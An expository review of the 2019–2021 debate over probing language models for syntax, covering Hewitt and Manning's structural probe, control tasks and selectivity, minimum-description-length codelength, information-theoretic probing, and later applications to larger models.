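# The dispute over probing language models for linguistic structure

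## What a probe is, and how one found parse trees in BERT

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train to read a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's parse tree, from a language model's internal vectors. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers in natural language processing disputed what a high probe score shows. It might show that the language model encodes the property, or that the probe learned the task from its own training examples. Some doubted that the score established either. The dispute also bears on a disagreement between Christopher Manning of Stanford University and Emily Bender of the University of Washington over whether a system can learn meaning from text alone.

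### Word vectors, parse trees and probes

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. Older methods such as word2vec gave every word a single vector, a type-level embedding, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. ELMo and BERT, the leading models of 2018 and 2019, produce contextual embeddings, which depend on the rest of the sentence. ELMo learned by predicting the next word in text read forwards and backwards, and BERT by filling in hidden words. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

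Neither model received any grammatical annotation in training. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, which is the root. The Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English, contains Wall Street Journal sentences with hand-made parses, and software can convert these into dependency trees.

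There was some reason to expect that a model would learn syntax by predicting words. Stanford NLP's 2019 explainer *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. A model that connects "was" with "chef" will better predict what the chef does next.

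To test for such knowledge with a probe, researchers run parsed sentences through the language model and store its vector representations. They keep the language model's weights fixed while training the probe to predict the annotation from these vectors, then score the probe on new sentences. Since the probe's only input is the vectors, and the language model was never trained on trees, a high score seemed to mean that the model had learned grammar on its own. The explainer already drew a narrower conclusion, that a probe answers only the proxy question of whether the model encodes the property "in a manner extractable by my probe".

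### The structural probe

Most early probes labelled words one at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for entire trees. They used the fact that a tree defines a distance between any two words, which is the number of links on the path between them. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 rebuilds the tree, except for the direction of its links. If the distances between the words' vectors matched the distances in the tree, the geometry of the vectors would encode it.

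A representation has to hold much besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning did not expect a match in the raw vectors. Their probe is a matrix B that first maps each vector into a new space, usually a smaller one. The predicted distance between words i and j, with representations hᵢ and hⱼ, is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

that is, subtract one vector from the other, apply B, and add up the squares of the resulting coordinates. The entries of B are the only thing the probe learns. Training chooses them to minimise

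Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the true tree distance, |s| is the number of words in sentence s, and the outer sum runs over all training sentences. A sentence has |s|² pairs of words, so the division stops long sentences from dominating. The Stanford NLP explainer prints this loss without the absolute value. Taken literally, that version has no minimum, because stretching all the distances would lower it for ever.

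A toy case shows the procedure. In "dogs chase cats" the tree distances are 1 from "dogs" to "chase", 1 from "chase" to "cats", and 2 from "dogs" to "cats". Suppose a model computes these vectors:

- dogs: (1, 0, 5)
- chase: (0, 0, 0)
- cats: (0, 1, 5)

The third coordinate could stand for something the two nouns share, such as naming an animal. The raw squared distances are 26 from "dogs" to "chase", 26 from "chase" to "cats", and 2 from "dogs" to "cats". To turn distances into a tree, the method takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here that tree wrongly links "dogs" to "cats". If B drops the third coordinate, the words move to (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), the squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, and the spanning tree links each noun to the verb.

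The same case shows why squaring helps. Without it, the distance from "dogs" to "cats" would be √2, about 1.41, but the tree requires 2. Ordinary distances of 1, 1 and 2 are possible only if the three points lie on a straight line with the verb in the middle. If we add a third dependent, as in "dogs chase cats daily", no arrangement works, because the verb would have to be the midpoint of three pairs. Squared distances work if each link has a direction perpendicular to all the others, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them. A 25-word sentence needs 24 such directions. Hewitt and Manning found by experiment that squaring worked better but left the reason open. Andy Coenen and colleagues later supplied a theoretical motivation.

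Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. A second probe therefore predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, as the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² of its transformed vector. The deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent. In the toy case, the matrix that fits the distances also gives the right depths (0 for the verb and 1 for each noun), but Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix for depth.

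### What the probe recovered

Their main measure is UUAS, the percentage of a tree's links, direction ignored, that the method recovers. They also computed a rank correlation, which shows how well the predicted distances put all pairs of words, linked or not, in the right order. On the test sentences of the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Manning obtained these scores:

| Input to the probe | UUAS | Distance correlation |
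|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next (word chain) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's type-level embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Averages of those embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Those embeddings after an untrained network (Proj0) | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The top scores should be read against the baselines. The word chain reaches 48.9 because nearly half of all links in the corpus join neighbouring words. Proj0 has ELMo's capacity but random weights, so training accounts for about 17 of ELMo's 77 points. Most of Proj0's gain over the chain comes from small departures from a straight line. BERT-large leads Proj0 by 22.7 points, but this comparison is less exact because Proj0 imitates ELMo's design. On depth, the probe found the root of the sentence 90.1 per cent of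 the time with BERT-large at layer 16, against 64.4 per cent with Proj0. Type-level embeddings gave 54.3 per cent, so word identity alone is a strong clue to the root.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions B could map into. Scores stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, although the models' vectors have 768 or 1,024, so the information the probe uses occupies a small part of the space.

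Hewitt and Manning say that their probe tests an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge. The vectors must give the right tree distance for every pair of words in a sentence, whether or not the two are directly linked, and this must be a property of the whole vector space. They expected that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better. If their probe had failed, the model might still have stored syntax in another form. Its success shows that one simple map, the same for every sentence, recovers most links. This result does not by itself show how much of the recovery the probe learned from its training trees, a problem that control tasks would soon address. Manning's later argument about meaning went further than this paper did.

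### A parser of the same size

The first of two direct criticisms concerned the design of the probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) kept the matrix B and the distance formula and changed only the training loss, using one from an established parsing method, the structured perceptron. This loss is the sum of the predicted distances along the correct tree minus the sum along the minimum spanning tree. It is zero when the two trees coincide, whatever the individual distances are.

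Suppose that, for the toy sentence, B gives squared distances of 3, 3 and 4 instead of the correct 1, 1 and 2. The parser only has to place linked words nearer than unlinked ones, so the spanning tree is still correct and the parser's loss is zero. The structural probe's loss counts an error of 2 on each of the three pairs, because the probe has to get every distance right.

On multilingual BERT, the parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Hall Maudslay and colleagues then rebuilt each predicted tree and measured distances along its links, which almost closed the gap in correlation and left the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006. They tentatively recommended UUAS because it is better understood, and argued that anyone proposing a new measure should have to justify it.

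A reviewer objected that a loss which builds in the tree can no longer show whether the trees arose in the model on their own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, rewritten as tables of distances. The reply is fair about supervision, but the two losses test different hypotheses, and only the structural probe tests the strict one that Hewitt and Manning had stated. If two probes with the same number of parameters differ by 11 points on the same vectors, UUAS cannot be read more loosely as the amount of syntax in a model. In most of these languages, the structural probe's figure was too low.

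### Nonsense words

The second criticism was that probes might rely on meaning as well as syntax, since meaning gives away much of the grammar in ordinary text. A probe could link "dogs", "chase" and "cats" correctly based on what dogs usually do. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tried to remove these clues by training probes on normal English and testing them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much". The word endings and the parse stayed the same, so a probe that relied on syntax alone should have done equally well.

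All the probes did worse. With the perceptron parser as the probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2, an OpenAI model that processes text only from left to right. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline built from type-level embeddings and word positions. The structural probe's results were reported as distance correlation. On that measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for the sentence length shrank by 53 per cent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's lead shrank by 77 per cent. GPT-2 fell just below the plain word chain, with 0.580 against 0.584.

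Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that existing probes use meaning and should not be cited as evidence that BERT encodes syntax, but they did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. A probe trained on normal text may have learned to rely on meaning even where a purely syntactic signal was available. A fair test would also train probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. The invented words were also new to the language models. Word meaning can't easily explain the 20-point lead that remained, so the experiment is better evidence that normal scores are inflated than that they reflect no syntax.

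They also criticized the target itself, an undirected tree without labels. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation labels of a standard annotation scheme raises the number to over a billion.

### Structural probes on newer models

Probing has since become less common. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and its successors. Probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, though BERT alone still accounts for 30 per cent of the results the review collected. Researchers have nonetheless applied the structural probe to larger models, with additions that address some of the early complaints.

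The structural probe gives "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" the same shape, because it doesn't recover the label or direction of a link. To add both, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a "polar probe", in which the distance between two words still shows whether they are linked and the direction from one to the other shows how. Its loss has a second term that makes links of the same type parallel and links of different types perpendicular. The angle then identifies a subject or an object, and its sign shows which word is the head, the one the other depends on. The probe recovered 70.2 per cent of links with the correct label and direction in BERT-large, 62.9 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 60.6 per cent in Mistral-7B. It worked best with about 128 dimensions, close to the 2019 figure.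 On a network with random weights it distinguished the types no better than chance, so the probe probably does not create the categories by itself.

BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, beats Llama-2 and Mistral, which have 7 billion each. This is less surprising given that Llama-2 and Mistral process text from left to right, so a word's vector contains nothing about the words after it.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that probes become much less accurate at identifying links as the distance between two words in the sentence grows. With a few adverbs between subject and verb, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points. For links at depth 10 in the tree, the probes did about as well as the raw vectors. In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".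 The 2019 explainer had shown a probe keeping subject and verb close across several intervening nouns in BERT-large, but only for a handful of example sentences. In the 2025 study, a word's predictability had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the help from meaning that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found doesn't come from probes doing better on expected words.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke UUAS down by grammatical relation in five models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. UUAS is high for fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries but low for adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", though these are about as frequent as passive auxiliaries. In BERT-base, the average distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of words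 that serve as the head together explain 74 per cent of the variation between relations. Relations with more varied heads are harder to recover. Vigneaux and colleagues read this effect as a measurable limit on abstraction, because a fully abstract code for "subject of" would not depend on which verbs take subjects.

The probe can also trace how a tree builds up from layer to layer. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) scored the links inside small phrases separately from those that join the main verb to its dependents. In BERT, the links inside small phrases appear in lower layers and the main verb's links in higher ones, while in GPT-2 both appear at about the same depth. They also propose that the main verb's links are best built within a certain range of layers, because BERT-base made agreement errors when these links appeared early and BERT-large when they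 appeared late. That proposal rests on 16 errors in one model and 17 in the other.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that a probe can pick up a regularity that its training distances did not contain. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In the training trees, one link separates the embedded subject from its verb in all three questions. Yet in most layers of all 13 models they tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, the probe placed the two words closer together in the "think" version than in the "see" version, and further apart in the "expect" version. The shifts are modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. Chen and Chin favour an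 account from Noam Chomsky's theory of clause structure. The "think" version also differs in pronoun and tense, and they had to intervene on the models to address this confound.

None of this measures how well a model handles grammar in use. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian, Manning and colleagues trained structural probes on 32 models and compared UUAS with scores on BLiMP, a test of whether a model assigns higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair. Across models, UUAS explained about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP scores, and the relation was not statistically significant. For some of the hardest sentence pairs, they also checked whether the probe had found the link that determined which sentence was grammatical, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases.

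## Separating the probe's own learning from what the representation holds

A probe learns from thousands of annotated sentences, so part of its score may come from those sentences and not from the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves the whole input, a complex enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt's explainer of the same year, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the representation to a camera. We can train a network to classify a camera's pictures, but we don't say the camera learned to classify them.

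The easiest thing for a probe to learn by itself is which label each word usually takes. A contextual embedding of "dog" usually still identifies the word, so the probe can learn from its training data that "dog" is a noun, whether or not the embedding encodes part of speech. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe can label many of them correctly this way.

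### Control tasks

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise in this way. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, drawn in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition, and it would keep that label in every sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, no language model can have learned them. A probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its vector and recalling that word's label from training, so it can only guess the labels of words that were absent from its training data.

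The linguistic task for dependency links is to identify the position of the word that each word depends on. The possible positions vary with sentence length, so Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "dogs" gets the rule "last" and "chase" gets "first", then in "dogs chase cats", "dogs" attaches to "cats" and "chase" attaches to "dogs".

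They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real task but is poor at memorising. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. The simplest probe for links was a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix. The MLP probes in the table have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units by default.

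| Task and probe | Setting | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Links, bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
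| | weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Links, MLP | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The running text of the paper gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, which is the figure for dropout.

In tagging, the MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its small advantage on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises enough to get 71.2 per cent of the random labels right. The MLP predicts links slightly better under the random rules than under real syntax. ELMo may still hold syntax, since three fixed rules may be easier to learn than English grammar.

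Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain a probe. It made the linear and bilinear probes more selective but did not consistently help the MLPs. This may be partly because dropout is meant to improve performance on new data, and a memorised list of words already works on new sentences. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was far more effective. It lowered the MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points in tagging and 12.2 points on the control task. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in tagging, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary, but on links it lowered accuracy too much to be useful.

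Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer was better for tagging than its second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also scored higher on the first layer, 97.2 against 96.6. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a clue to the tag. If so, the second layer might represent parts of speech just as well.

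A similar problem affects the comparison with Proj0, the untrained network that served as a baseline for the structural probe. With an MLP probe, Proj0 reached 97.1 in tagging and ELMo's second layer 97.0, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from training. But selectivity was 1.6 for Proj0 and 8.8 for ELMo, which means the probe on ELMo had less help from word identity and must have used something else. According to the explainer, the result for the two ELMo layers fits the word-identity hypothesis but "merely reopens the question". The result is also less consistent on links than the paper suggests, because the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

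### Two objections

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probing needs a baseline but criticised the control task. They pointed out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it almost perfectly. The table gives each word the label it had in the training data, and gives unseen words the most common label. If 3 per cent of the test words are unseen, and the most common label is wrong for four in five of those, the table scores 97.6 per cent. The control task also removes the ambiguity of real language, because it gives a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English, the same label everywhere.

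This narrows what selectivity can show, though it does not refute Hewitt and Liang, who designed the task so that only memorising would solve it. The control task doesn't test for other things a probe might learn from its training data, such as how to combine several clues into a tag. In a possible case that Hewitt and Liang describe, their MLP often tagged names like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, though the corpus tags them as singular. The linear probe did this less often. They suspected that the MLP had combined two separate signals, the plural ending and the word's status as a name, into a distinction of its own. Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the most accurate probe available, replied that the MLP still made fewer errors overall.

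Their other objection is that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Speakers do have to learn words one by one, but it matters whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. A probe can read from ELMo's vector that "dog" is a noun if ELMo has stored that fact, but if the probe learned it from the treebank, its correct answer is no evidence about ELMo. Selectivity is therefore still useful as a warning that the probe may have learned the answers itself. The objection is stronger against choosing a probe for its high selectivity, because a probe that can't handle words individually may miss knowledge that the language model holds word by word.

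### Codelength

Choosing a probe by its selectivity is also difficult in practice, because researchers must search through many settings, and a setting that suits one control task may not suit another. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed replacing accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve it.

Suppose Alice has a set of representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.074 bits at p = 0.95. The sum over all labels is the cross-entropy, the loss that probes are trained to minimise. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the codelength must also include the bits needed to send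 it to him. A probe that has memorised thousands of words takes more bits to send than one that has learned a simple rule.

Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a representation, yᵢ is its label, and θ stands for the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, β, and E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe β to someone who knows only α. The second is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels. Training minimises the sum of the two. If a weight's exact value hardly matters, its distribution can stay wide, and Alice can send it at low precision in few bits.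 Voita and Titov chose an α that favours dropping whole units, so the probe gets smaller during training.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without any prediction, and both train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue to the end of the data:

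L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(Yᵢ₊₁ | Xᵢ₊₁)

The first block has t₁ labels, each with K possible values. The probe pᵢ is trained on the first i blocks, and Yᵢ₊₁ and Xᵢ₊₁ are the labels and representations of the next block. This code is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. Voita and Titov began with 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

Take eight labels with two possible values, in blocks of two, two and four. The first two cost 1 bit each. Suppose the representations have a clear pattern, so that the probe gives the correct labels a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third. The total is

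2 × 1 + 2 × 0.322 + 4 × 0.074 ≈ 2.9 bits

With random labels the probe learns little from the early blocks. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the total is

2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.737 ≈ 6.9 bits

This is not much less than the 8 bits Alice would need without a probe. Both probes still get all of the last four labels right, because a probability of 0.6 for the correct label is enough to choose it over the other one. The probes therefore differ only in codelength on that block, not in accuracy.

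The two codes also explain why Hewitt and Liang's adjustments worked. A small hidden layer limits the probe's complexity, which the variational code accounts for, and a small training set limits the amount of data the probe learns from, which the online code accounts for.

### What codelength showed for ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on the same data, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the linguistic task first and the control task second.

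| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (type-level embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The two measures disagree at layer 0, where accuracy is higher for the random labels but the code is shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov then tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, all except the two with 50 units, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

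They call accuracy wrong in those eight cases, which is a little unfair. Layer 0 ignores context, so no probe can tag both "love" the noun and "love" the verb correctly. The control task gives each word only one label, so it really is easier to solve at layer 0. Accuracy misleads only if we treat it as a measure of how much structure the vectors contain. The shrunken probes show the difference in effort. At layer 1, the tagging probe kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the control probe kept 272 and 260.

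The codelength for tagging also barely depends on the probe's design. With the variational code at layer 0, it ranged from 159 to 163 kbits across the ten designs. The control task's codelength varied more, from 254 to 336 kbits, so the ranking of the two tasks is more reliable than the exact ratio between their codelengths.

Codelength favors the first of ELMo's contextual layers, while selectivity favors the second. Encoding the tags takes 85 kbits at layer 1 and 103 at layer 2, whereas the layers' ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed. But the shorter code at layer 1 doesn't rule out Hewitt and Liang's explanation. The control labels also take fewer bits to encode at layer 1, so word identity is easier to recover there, and that could shorten the code for the tags too.

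The ranking can also depend on how much data Alice has to send. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) ran the same tagging task with the same probe design on datasets of different sizes. The code was shortest for layer 0 with 461 examples and for layer 1 with 474,838. As the dataset grows, the advantage shifts from representations that a probe can use at once to those that eventually allow better predictions. Whitney and colleagues therefore count only the loss above a set target. On their measure, 461 examples were too few to rank the layers. The researcher still has to choose the target and the probe.

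Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, select the best probe for each representation by its Bayesian evidence, a measure closely related to codelength that favours a good fit and penalises needless complexity. In 28 tasks, random representations never outperformed trained ones. For BERT, the best probe was sometimes linear and sometimes not, which is a reason not to use one design for every comparison.

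### Trained and random networks

In their other test, Voita and Titov compared ELMo, on seven tasks, with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. In tagging, on a larger corpus than before, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one. The variational code was 209 kbits long for the trained network and 273 for the random one, and the online code was 192 against 294. When the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two linked words, accuracy was 94.0% against 90.3%, and the variational code was 80 kbits long against 103.

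The evidence here is weaker, although Voita and Titov present it as a further case where codelength shows a difference that accuracy obscures. The random network made almost twice as many tagging errors as the trained one (4.3 per cent against 2.2), while its code was only 31 or 53 per cent longer, depending on the method. In one case, the variational code was shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kbits against 56.8). This was at layer 2 in coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where the online code was shorter for the trained network.

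A cleaner test set may also help separate what the probe learns from what the representation holds. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 probing datasets and found that many test items were repeated from the training data. By their count, a probe could solve 97 per cent of the Penn Treebank tagging items with memorised labels. They removed those items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. An MLP probe then scored 84.3 per cent on the trained model and 48.8 on the random one, a gap of about 35 points, compared with about 14 on the full test set. Most of the other datasets also showed a clear gap after filtering. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that codelength may not be necessary for large datasets of this kind, though they did not intend a general criticism of the method. Unlike codelength, filtering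 does not measure how much training the probe needed.

Control tasks seem more common than codelength in recent work on larger models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of Llama-family models, cites Voita and Titov's concern about accuracy but answers it with control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns the random labels to positions in a model's written reasoning instead of words, because a probe could exploit position there. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) keeps Hewitt and Liang's design for parts of speech and dependency relations, where memorising words still solves the control task. In its tasks on the statistics of word sequences, no test sequence occurs in the training set, so memorising sequences doesn't help. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight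 Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses codelength, but applies it to explanations of a model's output instead of linguistic structure. Neither method protects against a misleading clue in the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes that told three kinds of reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B with 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once they removed the effects of the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A signal that easy to find would probably also have given high selectivity and a short code.

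## Why encoded information may say little about the model

Control tasks and codelength both penalize complex probes. Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe, however complex, because they use "information" in its information-theoretic sense.

### Probing as a measurement in bits

Let T be a word's label, such as its part of speech, and R its representation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to state the label with no other clue. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the number it takes for someone who already has the vector. The difference is the mutual information:

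I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Label frequencies in a treebank give a good estimate of H(T). H(T|R) is harder, because it depends on the true probability p(t|r) of each label given each vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies an estimate, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy H_q(T|R), here averaged per word, splits into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, or the number of bits that the probe's errors waste. It is never negative, so

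I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so that H(T) is 1 bit, and each vector makes one of the two 90 per cent likely. H(T|R) is then 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. A probe that gives the likelier tag a probability of only 70 per cent has a cross-entropy of 0.637 bits, so its estimate of the mutual information is 0.363 bits. A better probe can raise the estimate to 0.531 bits but, given enough test data, no higher.

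On this definition, a strong probe cannot exaggerate what a vector encodes, and a weak one will understate it. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe reveals structure or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because learning to predict the label from the vector is the same as measuring the information the vector contains about the label.

### The sentence already holds the syntax

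The definition has an awkward consequence. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can add information about something else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so the vectors can't hold more information about T than S does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the sentence is also recoverable from the vectors in principle, and the inequality applies again in the other direction:

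I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

All the terms must therefore be equal, which means that BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. The proof does not depend on what BERT has learned, so it applies equally to an untrained network, provided that network also gives different sentences different vectors.

The proof assumes that no two contexts share a vector. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, though they ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a related property of decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right family that includes GPT-2 and Llama. In these models, two different texts almost surely give different vectors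 at their last word. The difference between the two vectors is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that random initial weights have zero probability of falling in it, and training does not move them there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues also compared 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same final vector in any model they tested. They reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors of a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

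This doesn't fully justify the assumption, which concerns every word, not only the last. GPT-2 gives "love" the same vector at the start of "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", because it computes the vector before reaching the next word. A probe therefore can't determine from that vector whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The theorem still holds for the full sequence, since all the vectors together determine the sentence. But most probes receive only one or two vectors at a time, and in a left-to-right model these may not contain all the information in the sentence. BERT doesn't have this problem because each word's vector depends on the words on both sides, although Nikolaou and colleagues' proof doesn't cover BERT.

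### What context adds

Because the total tells us nothing about BERT in particular, Pimentel and colleagues compared it with a baseline. A control function c takes a contextual embedding, works out which word it belongs to, and replaces it with a type-level embedding of that word. This strips out the context. The gain is the information lost in the process:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

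They estimated both entropies for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLP probes of varying design for each estimate and keeping the best. The baseline in the table is fastText, type-level embeddings learned from text. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of two linked words and predicted the relation between them. All figures are in bits.

| Task | Language | H(T) | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain |
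|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| | Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but its largest gain, in English, was 12 per cent of the total entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline.

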